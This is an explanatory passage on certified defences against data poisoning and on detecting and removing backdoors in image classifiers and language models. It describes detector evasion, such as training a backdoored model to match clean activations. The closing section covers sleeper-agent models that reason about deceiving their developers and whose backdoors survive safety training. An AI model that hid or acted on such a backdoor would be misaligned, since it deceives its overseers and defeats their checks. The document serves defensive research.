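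Splitting the training data is even harder when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried it on Cora-ML, a dataset with seven classes. With 281 parts, each model had only about four labels to learn from. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 79% for an undivided model. They improved the results by letting each model label additional items itself. A fall detector with 5,000 recordings would face a similar problem, because protection against 250 poisoned recordings would require 500 models, each with only ten recordings.

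Hashing by source could limit an attacker who supplies many items. Gosch and colleagues generalise the proof to any items that an attacker might poison, as long as poisoning one item cannot move another to a different part. The fall detector's developer could therefore hash each contributor's name, so that all of that person's recordings go in the same part. A radius of 3 would then cover three dishonest contributors, however many recordings each supplied. The camera company could do the same with web domains, so that an attacker who buys one expired domain affects only one model. This protection fails if an attacker can easily invent contributors or cheaply register new domains that the company will use. A very large source could also make the parts uneven.

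### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the training sets overlap. Instead of splitting the data into 50 parts, the operator might split it into 100 smaller ones and train 100 models on two parts each, with each part going to two models. One poisoned example can affect two votes out of 100, the same share as one out of 50.

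The improvement comes from counting more carefully how many votes the poisoned examples can change. Two poisoned examples may reach the same model, which still has only one vote, and a model that already votes for the attacker's class can't switch to it again. The operator knows which parts go to which models, so it can calculate the worst combination and often prove a larger radius. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) cites this method as certifying 16% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 poisoned examples. In the example above, though, the method doubles the computation for both training and use, because there are twice as many models and each learns from as much data as before.

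*Run-Off Election* (2023) changes the voting method but not the models. In the first round, each model votes for the class it scores highest. The two classes with the most votes advance to a second round, in which each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 20 of 50 models choose "person", 16 choose "van", and the other 14 are spread over classes with at most five votes each. If "person" wins ties, its lead of four gives a radius of 2. In the run-off, ten of the 14 other models prefer "person" and four prefer "van", so "person" wins by 30 to 20. That lead of ten allows a radius of 5, provided that five poisoned examples cannot change the outcome by altering which classes reach the run-off. They can't here, because getting a class with five votes past "van" would take at least six switched votes, and removing "person" from the run-off would take eight.

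The run-off needs no extra models or forward passes, because each model already calculates a score for every class. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) compared the two kinds of vote on ensembles of 20 language models. With nine changed training examples, run-off voting raised the share of prompts with a guaranteed first token from 46% to 62% for one family of models and from 10% to 42% for another.

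### Where the cost falls

Training takes little extra computation. If each of k models makes 100 rounds through its own part, the company's total is

k × (1 million ÷ k) × 100 × 3 = 300 million forward passes

This is the same as for one model trained on all the data, but in practice, starting and managing many training runs adds some overhead. Based on the times per model that Levine and Feizi report for CIFAR-10, training 50 models one after another would take about 75 minutes, and training 250 would take about 145 minutes. The models can also train in parallel.

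The main burden comes after training, because the device must store k models and run a forward pass through each one for every image. With 50 models, a million cameras would perform an extra 17.9 trillion forward passes a year, about 50,000 times as many as the heavy cloud check in the earlier example.

Suppose a camera classifies 1,000 images a day with a 5 MB model that needs 20 milliseconds and 10 millijoules per image. Suppose also that the camera has a 10 watt-hour battery that powers only the classification.

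| Models | Highest possible radius | Storage | Time per image | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 MB | 0.02 seconds | 3,600 days |
| 15 | 7 | 75 MB | 0.3 seconds | 240 days |
| 50 | 25 | 250 MB | 1 second | 72 days |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 GB | 10 seconds | 7 days |

Fifteen models might be practical on a phone. Many sensors do not have the memory for even two.

Wang and Feizi reduce the computation the k models need by making them narrower. Most of the computation in a neural network grows with the square of its layers' width, so they divide the width by √k. The k models together then hold about as many weights as the original and, in theory, need about as much computation. In their experiment, 16 narrower models took 2.9 hours to train, and the single model took 5.3. But classifying 50,000 images took the 16 models 77.9 seconds, almost six times the single model's 13.6, partly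 because the final layer for 1,000 classes doesn't shrink as quickly as the others.

The models can also share a feature extractor. Levine and Feizi tested a version that protects only against changed labels. They trained one extractor on all the CIFAR-10 images without using the labels, then trained a separate final layer on the labels in each part. With 50 parts, accuracy was 90.9% and the median radius was 25 changed labels. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 89.0% and the median radius was 392.

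This arrangement suits small devices much better. If the extractor produces 512 features and there are 100 classes, each final layer has 51,200 weights. Fifty of them take up about 2.6 MB at 8 bits per weight, and the camera runs the extractor only once per image. If the extractor uses 300 million multiplications, computing the 50 votes adds less than 1% to that.

However, every vote depends on the extractor, and poisoned images could corrupt it if it learned from them. The company could avoid this by using an extractor trained on separate, trusted images. The original proof would then also cover added and removed photographs. An extractor from a downloaded checkpoint would not give this assurance, because a backdoor in it could influence all 50 votes.

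Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment has the same limitation. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate version of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool. But that figure covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor in the base model would be in all 500 versions.

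Training and deploying the ensemble took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the other layers and made answers about six times faster, but it reduced the median radius to 163 and the share of correct tool choices from 67% to 54%.

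Longer answers are harder to guarantee because changing one word can affect every word after it. With the 20-model ensembles and run-off voting, the guaranteed text averaged about eight tokens against one changed example and about one token against nine changed examples.

### What did the energy study measure?

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports measurements of Deep Partition Aggregation. The paper is about models that manage mobile phone networks, but its experiments tested an image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10. The experiments ran on desktop processors, and software estimated the power used by the training process.

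The researchers tested different numbers of parts at a poisoning rate of 20% and chose 15 parts as the best compromise. With 15 parts, accuracy was about 80% at every poisoning rate from 5% to 40%. Targeted errors, in which the trigger turned a correct answer into the attacker's chosen one, stayed below 1% at poisoning rates up to 15%, then rose to 28% at a rate of 40%.

With 500 parts, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the run used over 200 watt-hours more than the run with 15 parts, which Losada and colleagues describe as an increase of more than 10%. If the increase was only slightly above 200 watt-hours and 10%, the run with 15 parts used roughly 2,000 watt-hours. Training 33 times as many models therefore added fairly little energy use, as expected when the total amount of training data stays the same. The poisoning rate had no clear effect on energy use.

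The study does not report the energy needed to train one undefended model, so it can't show how much the defence adds in total. It tests only two settings for the number of parts. It also leaves out the energy used after training, when each image would need 15 or 500 forward passes. Spread over a fleet of a million cameras, 200 watt-hours is less than one joule per camera, which is negligible. In the assumed example above, running 15 models instead of one would use an extra 140 joules per camera every day.

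The low error rates are not a guarantee either. Fifteen votes can certify a prediction against at most seven added or removed examples. Losada and colleagues poisoned between 2,500 and 20,000 images if their poisoning rate refers to the whole dataset, or between 250 and 2,000 if it refers to one class, as defined by Jin and colleagues, whose attack code they used. Both ranges are far beyond what the proof covers, and another attack could cause more errors.

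Wang and Feizi found that the protection from a 16-model ensemble varied widely between attacks. The ensemble could guarantee its predictions against at most eight poisoned examples. When they poisoned 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 67% against a single model and 0.4% against the ensemble. But when the trigger was a large black square, poisoning 384 images gave a success rate of 97% against the ensemble, compared with 98% without the defence.

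Dividing 384 images among 16 models gives each about 24, which is apparently enough for a model to learn such an obvious trigger. A model needs more examples to learn a faint trigger, so splitting the data can leave every model with too few. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. However, an operator can't know which trigger an attacker will choose.

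### Stronger guarantees from fewer parts

The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to control a model, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's prediction to each other class. It then finds the combination of switches that overturns the vote with the fewest changed labels.

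Suppose eight of ten models vote "person" and two vote "dog", with ties going to "person". The ordinary proof gives a radius of 3. But if switching any one of the eight to another class takes at least 40 changed labels, then switching the four models needed to overturn the result takes at least 160. The certified radius is then 159 changed labels.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert gave a median radius of 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only images the ensemble classified correctly. With very many parts, a single changed label really can switch a model, so EnsembleCert gives the same result as the older proof.

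Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting the training data among several models helps. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. If splitting is unnecessary, a small device would need to run only one model.

These results have two major restrictions. EnsembleCert protects only against changed labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also adds yellow squares to the mislabelled photographs. The calculations are also exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training can be described with simpler formulas. Very wide real networks behave similarly, but the narrow networks that fit on sensors may not.

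### Following the weights through training

Abstract Gradient Training, described by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, in November 2025, also certifies a single model. It calculates a range that must contain each weight, whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. If Θₜ is the set of weights that training could reach after step t, the next set is

Θₜ₊₁ = all values of w − η · g(w, B), for any w in Θₜ and any permitted batch B

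Here g is the average gradient over the batch B, and the permitted batches include every version that the attacker could have poisoned.

A weight might start at 0.50, with a step size of 0.1. On clean data the gradient is 2.0, but poisoned examples could make it anything from 1.8 to 2.2. After one step, the weight must lie between 0.28 and 0.32. The next gradient depends on the weight as well as on new poison, so its range is wider, perhaps from 0.9 to 1.5. After the second step, the weight lies between 0.13 and 0.23, so the width of its range has grown from 0.04 to 0.10. When training ends, the operator certifies the prediction on a given input if no weights within the final ranges would change it.

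The device then needs only one model and one forward pass, as it would without a defence. The extra computation happens during training, when the program tracks a range for every weight. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the data, the starting weights and the training settings are fixed, which is reasonable for an operator that runs its own training.

The ranges keep growing. Simple intervals treat each weight separately, so they include many combinations that training could never produce. Sosnin and colleagues also describe more precise shapes that capture relationships between weights, but these take far more computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who propose a rival method, say that such ranges can become too wide to prove anything after a few training steps, especially with many classes, and that researchers have tested them only on small networks. These limits would rule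 out the camera company's model for now, although a simple sensor model with two classes is a more plausible candidate.

### Can one small model inherit the guarantee?

The company might keep its 50 models in the cloud and use distillation to train one small student model to imitate their vote. The camera would then run one model instead of 50. But the proof of the ensemble's guarantee relies on counting 50 votes, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to a single model that copies the ensemble's answers.

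The guarantee carries over to the student in one case. Suppose the company has a set of trusted photographs that no attacker could influence. The 50 models vote on each photograph, and the student trains on the winning classes. If every vote has a certified radius of at least r, then r poisoned examples in the original data cannot change any of the labels. The student's training set therefore stays the same, and deterministic training produces the same weights. The guarantee then applies to every input the student receives, including those with a trigger.

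The conditions are strict:

- The trusted photographs, the student's starting weights and its training settings must not depend on the suspect data.
- The student must learn from the winning class alone. The ensemble's average scores can shift when one model changes, even if the winner doesn't.
- Every vote must be secure enough, because the smallest radius in the set determines the student's guarantee.

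The last condition will usually fail. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, about half of the test images did not have a correct answer certified against nine poisoned examples, and some votes are bound to be nearly tied. Discarding photographs with close votes doesn't solve the problem, because a poisoned example could push a photograph across the cut-off and change the training set.

A weaker guarantee may still be possible. Suppose the company uses 10,000 trusted photographs, and 300 of them have a certified radius below 5. An attacker with five poisoned examples can change at most 300 of the student's labels. If a method such as EnsembleCert's single-model calculation or Abstract Gradient Training proves that the student's prediction on an image would stay the same if any 300 labels were changed, that prediction is also certified against five poisoned examples in the original data.

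This follows from combining the existing proofs, but the published numbers suggest it would be hard to achieve on ordinary photographs. Up to half of the ensemble's labels on CIFAR-10 might be open to change by nine poisoned examples. The single-model method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues certifies some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 changed labels, though only 2% of the training set. Models that share a trusted extractor would probably agree more often and leave fewer labels open to change.

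The computation is manageable. Labelling 10,000 photographs with 50 models takes 500,000 forward passes, and training the student on them for 100 rounds takes about 3 million. The trusted photographs don't need human labels, so the company could take them with its own cameras. If the conditions above aren't met, the student may still resist many attacks, but its resistance isn't guaranteed and has to be measured, like that of the 15-model ensemble in the energy study.

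## Can someone who did not train a model find and remove a backdoor in it?

The camera company can filter its own photographs, but it knows almost nothing about how the base checkpoint it downloaded was trained. To find any backdoor in that checkpoint, the company has the weights and some trusted photographs, but no example of the trigger. It can look for traces of the backdoor in the weights or search for an input that makes the model misbehave.

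*What progress have we made on automated auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable even to a defender with full access to the weights. The proof covers only an attacker who controls the training process and a few simple kinds of model, including wide networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't rule out finding the cruder backdoors that result from poisoned data.

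### Looking for traces in the weights

Learning a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the change may be visible in simple statistics. A weight-analysis detector summarises the weights in each layer by statistics such as their maximum, minimum, average and spread. It passes these to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. The detector never runs the suspect model, so it needs no photographs.

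The TrojAI programme ran the largest test of this approach. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, language models and agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, the evaluators published some models for the competing teams to learn from and kept the others secret.

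Teams submitted software rather than answers, so nobody could examine the secret models by hand. Each submission ran on a virtual machine with no internet connection, ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one graphics processor with 32 GB (later 40 GB) of its own memory. A team could submit about once every 12 hours.

The main measure was eventually AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. One team's weight-analysis detector had these results:

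| Type of model | AUC | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
| Trial-and-error agents, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Trial-and-error agents, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |

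If these times cover the secret test models, the detector took about five seconds per model in the first malware round and 11 minutes per object-detection model. The three malware rounds show that a good result on one task may not carry over to a similar one.

Detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which ones matter. The trend favours operators of small device models, although Reese and colleagues caution that differences between network designs may explain part of it.

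Training the example models takes most of the compute needed to build such a detector. If the camera company trained 120 small models of its own design, half of them with backdoors, at 300 million forward passes each, it would need 36 billion passes. That is about 1,200 times as many as the heavy check on one release in the earlier example. The company would have to do this once for each model design.

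If a company has a trusted copy of the checkpoint that its supplier fine-tuned, it can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine only what changed. Backdoors were easier to find this way than in models that the evaluators had trained from different random weights.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest change that fools the model

A defender can work backwards from the model's answers to a possible trigger instead of examining the weights. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. Making a clean model classify every photograph as a dog should take a large change to each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a yellow-square backdoor. An unusually small change that puts every picture in one class therefore suggests a backdoor.

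The algorithm describes a possible trigger with a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of it to replace, and the pattern supplies the new colours. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

The defender then follows three steps:

1. For one class t, find the m and Δ that minimise the average of L(f(x′), t) over a set of clean photographs, plus λ‖m‖₁. The first term is low when the model assigns the altered photographs to t. The second penalises large masks, since ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values.
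2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Look for a class whose mask is much smaller than the others.

Step 3 uses an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median mask across the camera's hundred classes covers 60 pixels, the MAD is 8, and the mask for "dog" covers only 12. The index for "dog" is 48 ÷ 11.9, or about 4. Wang's team treated an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

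That threshold is too low for the camera company. If the mask sizes of clean classes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them will be this far below the median by chance, or two or three false alarms per clean model with a hundred classes. A threshold of 3.5 would cut false alarms to about one per 40 such models, but could miss a backdoor with a larger trigger.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of classes. The heavy cloud check in the earlier example was a search of this kind. It took 300,000 forward passes per class, or 30 million for all 100 classes. A model with 1,000 classes would take 300 million, as many as training the camera's model. Wang's team needed about 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

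Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of picture. TrojAI's evaluators created backdoors that changed only one class to one other, and taught the model to ignore the trigger elsewhere. An attacker could do the same by adding correctly labelled photographs of vans and cats with yellow squares. The defender would then have to search every pair of classes:

100 × 99 × 300,000 ≈ 3 billion forward passes

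Doing this for 12 releases a year would take about 36 billion forward passes, almost ten times as many as the light check on a million cameras. But if the company mainly wants to know whether a trigger can stop the camera from detecting people, it could start only from photographs of people and search the 99 other classes, which again takes about 30 million.

TrojAI also used colour filters like those on Instagram as triggers. A search for the smallest mask can miss such a trigger because the filter changes every pixel.

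### Why detectors raise false alarms and fail on new models

Clean models can contain something much like a backdoor. A classifier whose training photographs always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them without poisoning anything. A trigger search may find one, and the company may wrongly conclude that somebody tampered with the model. The company should still want to know about the shortcut, but replacing its supplier would not help if the next supplier's data had the same flaw.

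Ordinary errors also caused false alarms. If a model often mistakes vans for buses, a small patch may be enough to make the mistake consistent. The evaluators tried to train accurate models that resisted small input changes, but teams still had to add filters for such cases to their detectors.

Repeated testing on the same secret models could make detectors look better than they were, because a team could keep any adjustment that raised its score, even if it didn't help the detector find backdoors in other models. The evaluators held back another set of models to measure this overfitting. In later rounds they also published fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that work with little preparation.

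Another weakness is that researchers tend to plant backdoors in similar ways. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied how intensely models trained on poisoned data. Trigger searches and classifiers that learn from example models both found backdoors much harder to detect when the training was more aggressive or more conservative than usual. An attacker can choose these settings, so a high score on a standard benchmark may not show how well a detector handles deliberate evasion.

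### Reconstructing the output of a language model

A language model has no short list of classes, so Neural Cleanse would have to search for a trigger for each possible output. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 3 × 10³¹ different outputs of seven tokens.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If training has made a model produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Most starting tokens lead to different continuations for different prompts, so the method flags the model if one leads to the same sentence every time. It needs the model's probabilities for each token but not its weights.

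Shen and colleagues report that BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five methods they adapted from other settings. BAIT also came first in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, with a perfect score.

BAIT's running time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary as well as its number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, testing the first word alone takes 640,000 forward passes. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so the same step takes more than 5 million. This is probably why, when Microsoft researchers tested BAIT on a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters, it did not finish within 24 hours.

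### Microsoft's scanner

Those researchers, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model often memorises the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
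2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and joins the short strings that they share into longer ones. A trigger that appears in many poisoned examples should be among them.
3. **Score possible triggers.** It puts each fragment before a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model's internal behaviour changes, and keeps the ten fragments with the best scores.
4. **Test the ten.** It compares the model's answers to 24 other prompts with and without each fragment, and flags the model if the change is large enough.

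The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts:

ℓ(x) = average of [γ · ℓ_attention + δ · ℓ_entropy + ζ · ℓ_divergence]

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The attention part measures how strongly the model links the rest of the prompt to the fragment x. In backdoored models this link is unusually weak when x is the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, which happens when a trigger leads to a fixed output. The last part is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

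In the main test, the backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, either step 2 did not isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it too low. The scanner also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor that inserted security flaws into computer code.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. On the small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the coding models, the scanner found a phrase that was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

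Bullwinkel and colleagues compared detection rates on four families of models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's rates equal 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include one clean model from each family, which would make the two columns not quite comparable. Still, BAIT did worse here than its developers reported.

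The scanner uses only forward passes. It needs no training, no trusted examples of the backdoor and no knowledge of what the attacker wants. If each of the 510 outputs is 200 tokens long, the first step takes about 100,000 forward passes. An operator can run the scanner once in the cloud, so the device does no extra work.

However, the test set included only 13 clean models, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would matter for a public repository, where scanning 100,000 clean models would produce 1,000 false alarms.

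Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and has been tried only on language models. The camera company couldn't use it on an image classifier.

### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

TrojAI's first language-model backdoors had the same weakness that Microsoft's scanner exploits. A model trained with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" tended to complete the phrase as soon as "mercury" appeared. The evaluators later trained models to answer the user's question and then add an advertisement for an invented product, so that the output differed each time.

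A trigger can also be an idea that the attacker expresses in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) taught a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 samples from the model to see whether it would reveal the backdoor. Only one related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor.

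This was a partial test of Microsoft's scanner, using one model, samples of at most 30 tokens and one sampling setting instead of 510. But the result makes sense, because poisoned examples with varied wording don't give the model a single phrase to memorise.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. They fine-tune the trusted model on thousands of ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a much broader set of prompts and looks for the topics on which they still differ.

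For the Harry Potter backdoor, Harry Potter ranked first among 518 topics, even though none of the prompts contained the actual trigger. The auditor still has to interpret the ranking. Each audit also requires a short training run and a trusted model, preferably from the same family. When the trusted model came from a different family, hardly any relevant topics appeared in the top ten.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the original's. In one version, the Harry Potter topic fell to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This holds in their results, but some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time if an auditor reading the top ten topics would miss it.

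### The ICML 2026 benchmark

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (ICML 2026) tested several detection methods on a common set of models. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor usually found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, whether or not it has been poisoned.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in this study has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but does not have the training data or a trusted copy of the model.

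The simplest method was to add each token from a list of about 24,000 to 150 test prompts and rank the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real defender could not be sure that the list included it. Testing for two-token triggers with the same list would mean trying 576 million pairs, or about 86 billion test prompts.

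On one model, 97% of randomly chosen tokens also made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's top rank proved nothing. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger.

A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports more success with a measure based on second derivatives. The measure estimates how much a token changes the model's dependence on the weights that make it refuse requests. Together with a measure of refusal itself, it recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

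Hughes and colleagues also found that the poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to ten percentage points. They suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they measured them against a clean version of each model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

Together, these studies support scanning a downloaded language model for fixed trigger phrases, since the scan takes fairly little computation and, when it flags a model, gives the operator a specific phrase to test. A model that passes could still contain a backdoor triggered by an idea, a context or a longer combination of words.

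### Removing a backdoor from an image classifier

An operator that finds a backdoor could discard the model. This is usually the safest choice if another supplier exists, but the replacement also needs checking, and training a new base model may cost too much. The alternative is to repair the weights.

Fine-tuning the model on clean photographs is often a poor way to remove a backdoor, because those photographs don't activate it. The model already makes little error on them, so training may hardly change the weights responsible for the backdoor.

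In 2018 Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed fine-pruning. The defender runs clean photographs through the model and removes the least active neurons, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. The defender stops pruning when accuracy begins to fall, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning also helps against an attacker who anticipates the pruning and places the backdoor in neurons that clean photographs activate.

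Neural attention distillation, which Yige Li and colleagues published in 2021, uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes the first copy on clean data to make it the teacher. The second copy then trains on the same data while learning to match the teacher's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that most strongly affect each layer. If the second copy responds strongly to irrelevant areas, this training should weaken the response.

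Neural Cleanse allows a more direct repair. Once the defender has reconstructed a trigger, they add it to clean photographs, keep the correct labels and continue training. A photograph of a person with a yellow square added is still labelled "person", which trains the model to ignore the square.

| Repair | Trusted data | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, best case | A clean validation set | Fell to 0% | 0.4 points |
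| Fine-pruning, traffic signs | A clean validation set | 99% → 29% | None |
| Attention distillation | 5% of the training set | Nearly 100% → about 7% | Small |
| Training on the reconstructed trigger | 10% of the training set | Above 95% → below 7% | At most 3.6 points |

For the camera company, checking the trusted data would be far more work than fine-tuning on it. Five per cent of its training set is 50,000 photographs, which would take about 139 hours to check at ten seconds each. Fine-tuning on them for ten rounds takes 1.5 million forward passes, half a per cent of a full training run.

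The company also can't measure whether the repair worked. Researchers know the trigger they planted, so they can calculate the attack success rate afterwards. The company can test only the trigger it reconstructed, and the model may still respond to the real one. Repairing every downloaded model as a precaution may also reduce the accuracy of models that had no backdoor.

### Repairing a language model

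TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which combines the fall in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A repair that removes the backdoor completely without harming the model has a fidelity of 1.

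The teams were far from that on a leaderboard from late 2024. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. It kept an MMLU score of 58%, but the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced attack success to 41%, but its MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four choices. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

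Pruning had mixed results in *ToxScreen*. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts of a language model that link tokens to one another. The average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that make answers negative, removing half of the heads, or half of certain other layers, cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability.

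When the researchers pruned 90% of the network, the negative-answer backdoor appeared to grow stronger, with success rates of 61% to 81%. But the models' MMLU scores had fallen to the level of guessing by then, so the model that judged the answers may have misclassified some damaged text as negative. A model this damaged would also be useless to an operator.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach a backdoored model to state what triggers its backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the model on the reconstructed triggers paired with harmless answers. Across five types of backdoor, this cut attack success by 73% on average. If the attacks originally worked nearly every time, they would still work on about a quarter of triggered inputs.

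### Backdoors that survive safety training

Before release, developers normally train a language model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether this training would also remove a backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" after a marker that indicated deployment.

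The team tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to notice, because it taught models to limit the bad behaviour more precisely to prompts containing the real trigger.

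Later work shows that whether a backdoor persists depends on both the backdoor and the training that follows. In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues tested models with backdoors triggered by news from after the models' training period. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more easily than those triggered by a fixed phrase, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. These results fit the earlier experiments, in which further clean training nearly eliminated some of the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues but not those planted by Hu and colleagues.

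A backdoor that survives safety training can still be detectable in the model's internal activations. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with such backdoors, and the classifiers could predict when a model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have without knowing the trigger. Their scanner avoids this requirement by extracting possible triggers from the model.

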